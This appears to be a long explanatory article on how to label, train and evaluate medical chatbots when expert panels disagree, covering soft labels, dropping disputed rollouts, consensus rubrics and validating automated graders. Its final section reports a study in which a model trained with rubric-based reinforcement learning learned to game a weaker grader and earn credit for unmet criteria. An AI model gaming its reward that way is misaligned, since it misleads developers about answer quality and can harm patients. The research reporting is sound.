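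Eye imaging shows a similar problem. Krause and colleagues' panel had to judge macular oedema from fatty deposits in a flat photograph, although doctors normally confirm it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. In 2020, Avinash Varadarajan and colleagues compared such judgments with OCT. Retina specialists reading photographs detected 82% to 85% of cases of oedema at the centre of the retina, but correctly ruled it out in only 45% to 50% of eyes without it. A network trained on OCT results to read the same kind of photograph detected 85% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 80% of eyes without it.

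The specialists in that study judged alone, so a panel might have done somewhat better. But if they were all looking for the same fatty deposits, discussion would mainly have made them agree about the deposits. The network was trained on the results of a better test, so it learned something it could not have learned from the specialists' labels. In Raykar and colleagues' breast-lesion experiment, training on biopsy results likewise beat training on the radiologists' majority opinion.

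Developers would most like to see a panel that discusses cases compared with one that only votes, using the same cases and checking both panels' answers against a biopsy or later follow-up. Neither these studies nor the cancer studies by Kurvers and colleagues made that comparison.

### Errors that every reader missed

A medical image directs a reader's attention to one thing, but a chatbot's answer can contain a dozen claims, and a reader may pass over a false one because the rest sounds right. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how often this happens in 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections.

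The researchers split the answers into sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked the sections that contained an error, and GPT-5 then checked the same sections. When the annotators disagreed with each other or with the model, the section usually went to two kinds of adjudicator: general practitioners who relied on their own knowledge, and fact-checkers who searched for evidence. The final pool had 834 sections, including a few in which the researchers had asked a chatbot to insert an error that nobody had found.

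Individual annotators had found only 21% of the errors the general practitioners confirmed, and 20% of those the fact-checkers confirmed. The medical professionals among them found the fewest, 12% and 11%. The AI researchers found over a third, perhaps because they had to look up at least one source for each answer and the professionals did not. The groups also marked different sections, so the comparison is rough.

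Before adjudication, pairs of these annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but in nearly all of those matches neither had marked an error. They unanimously marked an error in only six sections. Only 2% of GPT-5's alarms were correct when measured against the sections on which all the annotators agreed, but 90% were correct when measured against the adjudicated labels, so a developer who relied on the annotators' agreement would have rejected a good error detector.

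The true share of missed errors may be lower than these figures suggest. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators could read the earlier comments before giving their final judgment, and the question for the general practitioners began with "Assuming the comments are correct". The practitioners reported an error before that question in 65% of their judgments, and only after it in another 20%. The accuracy of those later reports depends partly on whether the comments were right.

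The two stages also used different standards. The general practitioners' instructions listed a reference to a non-existent publication as a minor error, but the first annotators did not have to check references, so those who ignored a false citation were following their instructions.

Even so, in 35% of their initial judgments, the general practitioners reported an error serious enough to hinder the patient's understanding or actions. Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers that other researchers had annotated. General practitioners confirmed an error in 51 of 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original annotators had left unmarked. Some of these errors were trivial, such as how to classify a cheese, but one was a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

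Here too, adjudicators disagreed about the right answer. Two general practitioners judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, but they reported errors in almost every section, so their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. The practitioners agreed with the fact-checkers on 73% of sections. The researchers chose all of these sections because something already looked wrong, so the figures don't show how adjudicators would do on ordinary sections.

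An AI model that reviews every answer alongside a panel can prompt the panel to recheck an answer that everyone passed, such as the one about the syrup. The model will not find every error. GPT-5 missed 173 of the errors that the general practitioners confirmed.

The developer must also avoid testing that same model against the resulting labels. GPT-5's original output found 71% of the errors the general practitioners confirmed. In fresh runs whose new alarms nobody had adjudicated, GPT-5 typically found 67%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 59%. Some of that gap may come from real differences between the models, but the original output had an unfair advantage because it had been used to help choose the questions. A random sample of the answers everyone passed, like the one in the Thai study, would help show how much both the physicians and the model had missed.

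### Reporting rules and regulators

Readers can judge a panel's labels only if they know how the panel worked, but researchers have often left this out. In 2013, Loes Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used expert panels and found widely varying methods and incomplete descriptions of them.

Reporting guidelines address part of the problem. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it if alternatives exist. They should also report how they handled indeterminate results and whether the people who set the standard knew the result of the test under study. In 2025, Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI, which extends the checklist to AI with items on how researchers collected and prepared their data, how they evaluated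 the model, and whether the model might be biased against some groups.

Researchers who follow the CLAIM checklist for AI in medical imaging report the annotators' qualifications and training, how much labels varied between annotators and when the same annotator labeled a case again, and how disagreements were resolved. The checklist's 2024 update recommends the term "reference standard" in place of "ground truth", which suits labels that a different panel might have given differently.

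Regulators ask for similar information. In its guidance on software that detects abnormalities in radiology images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to state whether their reference standard comes from a biopsy, a follow-up examination, another device or clinicians' readings. If it comes from clinicians, manufacturers should state how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, the instructions they received and how their judgments were combined. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled devices also covers the uncertainty in the reference standard and the variation between clinicians.

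These documents let developers use a majority vote, an arbiter or a discussion, as long as they explain and justify the method. Developers can also keep the panel's uncertainty in the score, as some researchers have done for skin conditions. The rules were written for diagnostic products and may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers a parent's question about fever. The chatbot's developer could still publish the same details, along with the physicians' first votes.

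## What models learn from votes, distributions and filtered data

Researchers can compare training targets by training copies of the same model on different versions of the same judgments. They have done this most often for soft labels, mostly using crowd workers' votes.

### Soft labels and majority labels

Singh and colleagues used three sets of crowd workers' labels, for ambiguous photographs, pairs of sentences in which the first might imply the second, and texts rated for politeness. They kept a pre-trained model fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it, once on majority labels and once on soft labels from the same votes. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) retrained a whole 86-million-parameter language model on the sentence pairs.

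| Data | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority → soft | Distance from the raters' votes, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Singh) | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Sentence pairs (Singh) | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness (Singh) | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 100 | 76.9% → 77.8% | 0.226 → 0.136 |

Accuracy here means matching the majority label, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Soft labels reduced the distance every time, but they raised accuracy significantly only on Singh and colleagues' sentence pairs. Kohli's much stronger model showed no significant rise on the same data, so that gain may be limited to weak classifiers. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in distance of 32%, but the figures in the table give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average 20%.

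The clearest benefit of soft labels is that the model learns which items divide people. In Kohli's test, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Soft labels still did best when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the 100 raters and tested on labels from the other 20.

Whether this counts as better calibration depends on what the probabilities are supposed to predict. Kohli's calibration error, measured against majority labels, rose from 0.036 to 0.098 with soft labels. If 60% of physicians would pass the fever answer, an automated grader that gives it a 60% chance of a pass is well calibrated to the physicians' votes but looks underconfident when the majority's "pass" is treated as correct.

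Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got similar results with 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 crowd workers. Soft labels cut the average loss on the raters' votes from 0.728 to 0.510, while accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.9%. Training on one randomly drawn vote per image on each pass did equally well. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, gave the highest accuracy, 88.2%. A developer who only wants the majority's answer may therefore have cheaper ways to improve a model than collecting more votes.

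### Label smoothing as a free alternative

*Label smoothing* makes a model less certain without any extra votes. It takes a fixed share of the probability, α, away from the majority label and spreads it equally over all the possible answers:

target for the majority's answer = (1 − α) + α / number of possible answers.

With α = 0.3 and two possible answers, the target for an answer that passed is 0.85, whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two.

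Kohli tried five values of α. The best reduced the distance 57% as much as soft labels did, because majority labels had made the model too certain about nearly everything. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, the figure was 47%. But none of these values helped Kohli's model identify which items drew disagreement. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with majority labels.

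Very strong smoothing (α = 0.5) beat soft labels on the most divided third of the items, with a distance of 0.143 against 0.167. It did worse on the clearest third, with a distance of 0.265 against 0.121. A developer with one label per answer can use smoothing to make a grader less confident, but not to decide which answers a physician should review.

### The number of raters

Few developers can pay for 100 physicians per answer. Kohli therefore trained models on smaller random samples of the votes and measured how much of the full benefit remained.

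| Votes per item | Benefit kept: distance from the votes | Benefit kept: identifying divided items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The distance depends mainly on the share of the largest group, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Identifying divided items takes more votes because it also depends on the shares of the less popular answers. When a sentence pair has three possible labels, three raters can only all agree, split two to one or all differ, which is a crude measure of how divided people are. Kohli found a similar pattern in 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes per conversation kept 90% of the benefit for distance and 62% of the benefit for identifying divided conversations.

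These figures are somewhat optimistic for small panels. Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, and a developer with five physicians wouldn't have those votes. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it can't show whether five votes on 2,000 answers are better than one vote on 10,000.

Keeping votes as a distribution can be worthwhile even with only five votes per item. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's test, models trained on five votes per photograph had a loss of 0.586 with soft labels and 0.560 when they drew one vote per pass. Models trained on majority labels had a much higher loss, 0.728, although those labels were based on about ten times as many votes. The difference between the two five-vote methods is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

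### Corrected labels and soft labels

A developer who replaces one physician's label with five votes gets new judgments as well as a record of how they divide. If the first physician had missed the list of warning signs, the new votes correct her mistake, and a model trained on them would improve even if the developer kept only the majority label. Singh et al. and Kohli avoided this problem by taking the majority label and the vote distribution from the same votes, but many earlier studies did not.

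Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 480 crowd workers to relabel images of digits, with about six workers per image. Some images were ordinary handwritten digits, and others were artificial blends of two digits. A model had produced the original labels for the blends, and the workers' majority vote differed from about a third of them. The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, for the most accurate of the three networks they trained.

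| Images | From corrected majority labels | From then using soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, workers agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, workers differed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Artificial, workers agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Artificial, workers differed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Where the original labels were poor and people agreed on the correct label, most of the gain came from correcting the labels. Comparing only the original labels with the soft ones would have made the whole gain look like an effect of soft labels. Soft labels still added some gain in every row, and they brought the network much closer to the workers' distribution on images the workers disagreed about. On disputed handwriting, the distance fell from 1.66 to 0.67.

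These soft labels contain more information than votes, though. For each of the ten digits, a worker answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", so one person could accept two digits. Some of the benefit may come from this better question format, which a developer could copy by letting physicians mark a verdict as unsure. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the results apply to medical images or language.

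### Models trained on individual consultants

There is less evidence from experts. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow independently labelled the same patient data. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels, then applied all 11 models to patients in another hospital's database. Pairs of models agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.255. The models disagreed more about discharging patients than about which patients would die (0.174 and 0.267, using a version of kappa for more than two raters).

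A hospital would therefore have got a noticeably different model depending on which consultant it hired to label its data. The consultants' views may not explain all of the difference, since models trained on small or inconsistent sets of labels also vary. Training two models on separate batches of the same consultant's labels would help measure that variation.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also found that majority voting consistently led to suboptimal models. In most cases, they got the best results by testing how well a model could learn each consultant's labels, then building a consensus only from the learnable ones. This removes careless labelling, but it can also keep the labels of a consultant who follows one crude rule, because they are very easy to learn. It can exclude a consultant whose labels are hard to learn because they reflect something missing from the recorded data, even though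 that consultant may be right.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

Wang and colleagues measured how closely the 32 ratings from their diffusion reward model match the spread of human ratings. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average amount ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's distance from the human ratings was 0.80 points for helpfulness and 0.85 for correctness. The dataset's overall distribution was farther from them, at 1.03 and 1.02.

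The model's ratings were therefore still off by most of a point, though some of that error was unavoidable because only a few people had rated each response. The raters were hired annotators, not specialists.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to train a chatbot, which scored 74.8 on a conversation test. Chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 71.5. This is weak evidence that learning the spread helps, because Wang and colleagues normally average the 32 ratings into one score when training a chatbot.

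The spread was more useful for deciding when not to rely on the reward model. On a test of choosing the most helpful of several responses, the model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.2% when the researchers excluded the 30% of choices with the highest uncertainty.

### Drop on disagreement

Reinforcement learning offers a similar option, which is to ignore an answer when its graders disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call this "drop on disagreement". They apply it in a common training method that has a model write a group of answers, or *rollouts*, to the same prompt. Each answer's *advantage* is

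advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Liu and colleagues replace an answer's reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers if two graders' ratings of it differ by more than a set share of the scale. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so it has no direct effect on the model.

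Suppose a chatbot writes four answers about a feverish child, and graders score each one from 1 to 5. With a threshold of 0.30, the graders' scores for an answer may differ by at most 1.2 points.

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average | Reward minus group mean, all kept | Reward minus group mean, with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | +1.13 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | +0.63 | +0.5 |
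| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.38 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.38 | 0 |

The graders in the experiments were language models, not physicians. Liu and colleagues also weighted each grader by its confidence, using

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the grader's probabilities over the ratings).

A grader that puts all its probability on a score of 4 gets a weight of 1, and one that splits it evenly between 2 and 4 gets a weight of 0.5. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with rubrics and tested it on about 3,900 HealthBench conversations.

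| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% |
| Best of five single graders | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| The same, with dropping | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| The same, with dropping | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, plain average with dropping | 29.5% |

Dropping disputed answers raised the score by 3 to 4 points in both direct comparisons. But the pair in the last row did worse with dropping and a plain average than either of its graders did alone (33.8% and 33.9%).

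Random differences between training runs may explain much of these results. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold on a sample of 1,000 prompts, the model scored 31.4% with nothing dropped, 27.3% with 2% of answers dropped, 33.0% with 5% and 30.1% with 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt so much and dropping 5% should help. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The sample used to choose the threshold also came from the same benchmark as the final test.

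Liu and colleagues trained each version five times and evaluated it on a science test that kept tuning and test data separate. Dropping with confidence weights scored 41.2% and the best single grader scored 40.6%, but the difference was not significant. The method looks worth trying, but the evidence that it beats a good single grader is weak.

### Consensus and expert rubrics

Developers can also remove disagreement earlier, when they write the rubric. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had three language models each propose 20 to 30 criteria per medical question. A fourth model removed faulty criteria, grouped those with the same meaning, and kept a group only if all three models had proposed it. This produced 49,046 criteria for 5,166 prompts.

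Two medical experts compared these criteria with ones from a single model, without knowing which were which. Each expert judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single model's. The comparison covered only 17 questions, and the improvement may be due as much to the reviewing model as to the agreement among the three.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model on each kind of rubric and made two changes in turn. First, they added a penalty for false statements. Under an ordinary rubric, an answer that omits the temperature at which a parent should seek help scores 0, and so does one that gets it wrong. With the penalty, an omission still scores 0 but a mistake scores −1. Second, when all eight answers in a group earned the same reward, they had another model compare the answers in pairs and counted a preference only if it stayed the same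 when the order was reversed.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 87.3% |
| Rubrics from one model (three versions) | 23.6% to 26.0% | 80.6% to 82.8% |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7% | 45.3% |
| Plus a penalty for false statements | 36.4% | 44.4% |
| Plus pairwise comparisons for ties | 39.0% | 74.7% |

Consensus rubrics improved medical answers but coincided with a collapse in the model's ability to follow instructions. The version trained with pairwise comparisons recovered 30 points, most of what was lost, but the comparisons affected only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups and are unlikely to explain a recovery that large. Each version was trained only once, so chance may account for much of these changes, including the medical gains.

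Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring three models to agree also has a drawback. If only one model had included a check of a syrup's dose against its current strength, the rubric would have left that criterion out.

Human experts can settle their disagreements before training too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI, a training data supplier, does this. One expert writes the criteria for a rubric, a second reviews them, and if the two disagree, a senior reviewer decides. The company produced rubrics this way for 1,000 training prompts, mostly about business writing, scheduling and similar office work.

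Training on these rubrics raised a small model's pass rate on the criteria by 15.5 percentage points on prompts it had not seen, and its scores on two outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Mehta and colleagues work for the company, but gains on outside tests are harder to dismiss than gains on the company's own test. The results show that adjudicated rubrics can train a model well. They don't show whether adjudication was worth the experts' time, because Mehta and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training. It may not have been, since in Gunjal and colleagues' medical test, rubrics that models had drafted from a reference answer did about as well as physicians' rubrics.

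### The cost of filtering

In the example of the four fever answers, Grader 2 may have rated Answer 4 low because it recommended a dangerous dose of syrup. Averaging the ratings would have slightly discouraged the answer, but if the filter drops it, the model learns nothing from it about the dose. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could remove cases like this, in which one grader correctly noticed a danger.

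A filter that drops few answers overall can still drop a large share of those on urgent cases. Suppose 10% of training answers concern urgent cases, and half of all serious disagreements fall on them. If the filter drops the answers with serious disagreement, and these make up 5% of the total, it drops 25% of the urgent answers and under 3% of the rest. The urgent answers that remain are also the easiest, since the graders agreed on them, so the model must learn to handle hard urgent cases from easy or routine ones.

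Experts may well disagree most about conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD. If a developer had removed the responses they disagreed on, the model would have lost the most guidance on suicide and self-harm.

A developer can check for this by counting dropped answers by topic and by how serious the case is. Physicians could then review a sample from any topic that loses an unusually large share of its answers. Another option is to use the lower of the two ratings when the dispute concerns safety. Answer 4 would then get a reward of 2, well below the group's new mean of 3.5, and training would strongly discourage it. But this gives the stricter grader a veto, even when that grader is wrong or merely applies Physician E's standard.

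Soft labels avoid the problem by keeping disputed cases in the training data. The model learns that physicians disagree about these cases, but not which side to follow.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained models on every kind of target from one expert panel and then compared their predictions with what happened to patients. Sylolypavan and colleagues came closest, using real consultants and patient records, but they compared only individual and consensus labels, and the consultants did not confer. The soft-label experiments used lay raters and models that choose between fixed categories. The experiments on dropping disputed answers used language models as graders.

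A direct test would start with physicians who vote alone, discuss the answers and vote again. The developer would train a separate copy of one model on each of the following: majority labels, Dawid-Skene estimates, soft labels from before the discussion, soft labels from after it, adjudicated labels, and only the answers the panel agreed on. Each version would need several training runs, since the results above show how much a single run can mislead.

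The choice of test could still determine which model scores best. A test set with majority labels favours the model trained on majority labels, and a test that measures distance from the votes favours the model trained on soft labels. For the predictive part of the fever question, the developer could avoid this bias by checking the models' risk estimates against what happened to the children. For the evaluative part, the closest substitute for those outcomes is the judgment of a new panel of physicians, who may well disagree too.

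## How to check an automated grader against a divided panel

Testing one model with human experts can take a full working year. In *GDPval*, experts made nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, for a total of about 2,000 hours. When an automated grader replaces the experts in training, its marks become the reward. If it passes answers that recommend a dangerous dose of syrup, training makes such answers more common.

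Developers usually check a grader by collecting several human judgments of each output, reducing them to a majority label, and counting how often the grader matches that label. This method can favour the wrong grader when the panel is divided.

### Scoring a grader that says 60%

Suppose one grader gives the fever answer a 60% chance of passing, which matches the share of the five physicians who passed it, and another gives it 99%. The table compares the two graders under four scoring methods. For the squared errors, lower is better.

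| Scoring method | Grader that says 60% | Grader that says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to pass or fail, compare with the majority label | Right | Right |
| Squared error against the majority label | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Squared error against one dissenter's vote | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Average squared error against all five votes | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The first method treats the graders as equally good. The second makes the 60% grader look badly underconfident. If the developer had consulted only one physician, and that physician had dissented, the same grader would look overconfident and count as wrong. Only the last method compares the graders with the whole panel. The better grader still has an error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), the lowest possible on this case. The developer should subtract this minimum before comparing graders across cases.

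### Partial credit and uncertain reference answers

Medical educators met a similar problem when they wanted to test students on questions that divide experts. Bernard Charlin and colleagues described their solution, the *script concordance test*, in 2000. A question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information, and asks how the information changes the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same questions, and

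credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer.

For example, a student suspects a urinary infection in a feverish three-year-old and then learns that she has a cough and a runny nose. If five of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and two choose −2, those answers earn 1, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

A developer could score an automated grader this way. On the fever answer, "pass" would earn 1 point and "fail" 0.67, so a grader that gave the minority answer would lose fewer points than it would under a majority label. But the most popular answer always earns the most, so the test doesn't reward a grader for identifying that the panel is split. A grader can also earn points by repeating an expert's mistake, such as Physician D's.

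In 2013, Matthew Lineberry and colleagues further objected that the test can give credit to two contradictory answers, one saying that a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and the other saying less likely. They also calculated that, on one existing test, someone who chose the midpoint for every question would outscore most examinees.

In a 2025 study, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 script concordance questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%, and GPT-4o about 64%. The models often matched medical students but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. They also chose the extreme answers, −2 and +2, too often. A model that gets the direction of the evidence right will still lose points if its answer is "much less likely" where most experts chose "less likely". Researchers could check how much this lowers the scores by merging the two answers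 on each side and rescoring the test.

David Stutz and colleagues developed another approach for models that diagnose skin conditions, in work first released in 2023. Several dermatologists had each listed possible diagnoses for a photograph in order of likelihood. Standard scoring merges these lists and treats the top diagnosis as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead estimated which sets of probabilities could plausibly have produced the lists, sampled many of these sets, scored the model against the most likely diagnosis in each, and averaged the results. They call this *uncertainty-adjusted* scoring and found that standard scoring had made the models look much better than the evidence justified.

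A simplified version works for pass-or-fail votes. Suppose the developer initially treats every possible share of approving physicians as equally likely. After a vote of three to two in favor of passing an answer, the chance that most physicians would pass it is 66%. After a vote of five to zero, it is 98%. A grader that passes both answers gets 0.66 points for the first and 0.98 for the second, instead of 1 point for each. If half of a test's answers had three-to-two votes and the other half had five-to-zero votes, a grader that matched every majority label would score 82%, and no grader could do better.

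The adjustment shows how much of a grader's apparent accuracy depends on labels that another panel might reverse. Neither the adjustment nor a soft label can correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### Forced choice and "select all that apply"

All these methods treat each expert's vote as her full opinion. A physician who thinks the fever answer could reasonably pass or fail must still choose one, and her vote then looks the same as one from a colleague who is certain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can lead developers to choose the wrong grader. The paper compares *forced choice*, where a rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where a rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

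An extreme example shows how the choice between the two formats can reverse a ranking. Suppose a developer wants physicians to review any answer that at least half of them think could reasonably fail. Of 100 answers, 50 are clearly good. The other 50 are borderline, and every physician thinks either verdict is reasonable but usually chooses "pass" when forced to pick one. The majority label is therefore "pass" for all 100.

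| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Selects all reasonable verdicts for borderline answers | Pass and fail | Pass only |
| Forced verdict on borderline answers | Fail | Pass |
| Agreement with majority labels | 50% | 100% |
| Correct decisions about which answers need review | 100% | 50% |

Grader X assesses every answer as the physicians do but breaks ties the other way. Grader Y fails to identify any borderline answer, yet it gets a perfect score on the usual test.

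Votes alone can't reveal how many physicians are in this position. Guerdan and colleagues describe it with a number, β, which is the chance that a rater who did not report a problem would have accepted that verdict as reasonable too. For the fever answer, 40% of the physicians chose "fail". If β is 0.3, the share who consider "fail" reasonable is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58,

which is enough to send the answer for review. If β is 0.1, the share is 0.46 and the answer goes through.

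To see how much graders differ, Guerdan and colleagues gave commercial language models 11 rating tasks in both formats, such as judging whether a summary was fluent or factually consistent. They asked each question ten times. On fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one common measure of agreement with forced-choice votes, but choosing it as the grader added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

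*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), by Guerdan and colleagues, used nine models and found that the usual method could select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method chose. The first version of the paper reported 34%. In an example from the guide to their software, the best grader ranks fourth under forced choice. These are the worst or most striking cases, and on some tasks both methods chose the same grader.

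The human raters in these datasets had only made forced choices, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. Guerdan and colleagues assumed values of β for them, based on the range they had found in language models, and used the same β for every item in a task. Physicians might be unsure far less often, or mainly about urgent cases. The researchers also defined success in terms of response sets, which favors methods that select graders by response sets. The experiments show convincingly that the format can change the ranking of graders, but not how often it would with a real panel.

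The remedies are still worth trying because they take little effort. A developer can add an option such as "either verdict is reasonable", with instructions on when to use it. If the votes already exist, the physicians can judge a small sample again in both formats. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete information. A developer who can't collect new judgments should at least compare the grader with the vote shares, which worked nearly as well as response sets when β was below about 0.2 to 0.3.

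### What matching human agreement establishes

Developers often compare how often a grader agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with one another, as HealthBench's developers did with physicians. In *GDPval*, the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, which OpenAI describes as a gap of only five points. This comparison is hard to interpret, and a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the grader is almost as good as an expert.

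A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than any of them. If physicians split 60 to 40 on every answer, two picked at random agree 52% of the time, while a grader that always sides with the majority agrees with a physician 60% of the time.

The highest rate at which a grader could agree with an expert on *GDPval* depends on how the experts' disagreement is spread across comparisons. Suppose each comparison has two possible outcomes. If experts split about 82 to 18 on every comparison, two experts agree 71% of the time, and the best possible grader would agree with an expert 82% of the time. If experts are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, two experts still agree 71% of the time, but the best possible grader would also agree with an expert 71% of the time. The grader's 66% is therefore between 5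 and 16 percentage points below the highest possible rate.

A shared preference for one model's style can also make the experts and the grader agree more often without judging the work any better. OpenAI acknowledges that the experts may have recognised some models' work, since its own models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading and does not offer automated grades for all 220 tasks.

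Higher agreement is possible when the criteria are precise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice. A language model grades each answer using the criteria relevant to the question. They checked this grader against six experts who had not helped to write the criteria. The grader's kappa with these experts was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an earlier grader that scored answers on general principles. Agreement was perfect on questions about users' health data but only 0.66 on explanations, a difference that reporting only the overall figure would hide.

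An overall figure can also hide whether a grader tends to pass bad answers or fail good ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are good. One grader passes all 80 and also 10 of the 20 bad ones, while another fails all 20 bad answers and also 10 good ones. Both are right 90% of the time, but training with the first would reward half of the bad answers.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models that checked whether sources were relevant to a claim and supported it. Models with similar overall scores differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. The most expensive models weren't consistently better.

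Contested cases deserve a separate score too. Six models had helped to label the citations, and a human reviewer ruled on the 378 decisions where they disagreed. Individual models matched these rulings in 38% to 85% of cases on relevance and 43% to 67% on factual support. Many relevance disputes concerned a source that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim, and the criterion didn't cover such sources. Clearer instructions might have helped more than a better model. The rulings came from one person who had seen the models' verdicts, so they are a weaker reference than an independent panel's would be.

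*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents that language models used as graders can give the same output different scores from one run to the next. A developer should therefore run the grader several times on each answer before comparing its scores with the panel's, and report how much the grader's scores vary.

### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

A grader that passes all these tests can still fail in training, because the model learns to write answers that the grader overrates. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers have a flaw that raises their reward by 0.3. By the standard formula for reinforcement learning, with β (here the strength of training, not Guerdan and colleagues' measure) set to 10, training multiplies the odds of such answers by e^(10 × 0.3), or about 20. The flaw then appears in 17% of answers. An agreement test on the original answers would have shown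 it in at most 1% of cases.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with rubrics. The grader was GPT-4o mini in some runs and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models from different companies, which had no influence on training, then checked the results against the same rubrics.

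Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the three judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the scores the judges gave rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit, and counted those that all three judges marked as unmet.

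| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the model was mostly learning how to earn undeserved credit from the weaker grader. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The medical model trained with the weaker grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

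The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, counted something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. For example, a grader might pass the fever answer on "lists the warning signs and says when to seek urgent care" when the answer only lists the signs. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about one-seventh as many. Filtering out answers on which two graders disagree would miss many of these errors, because both graders can make the same one.

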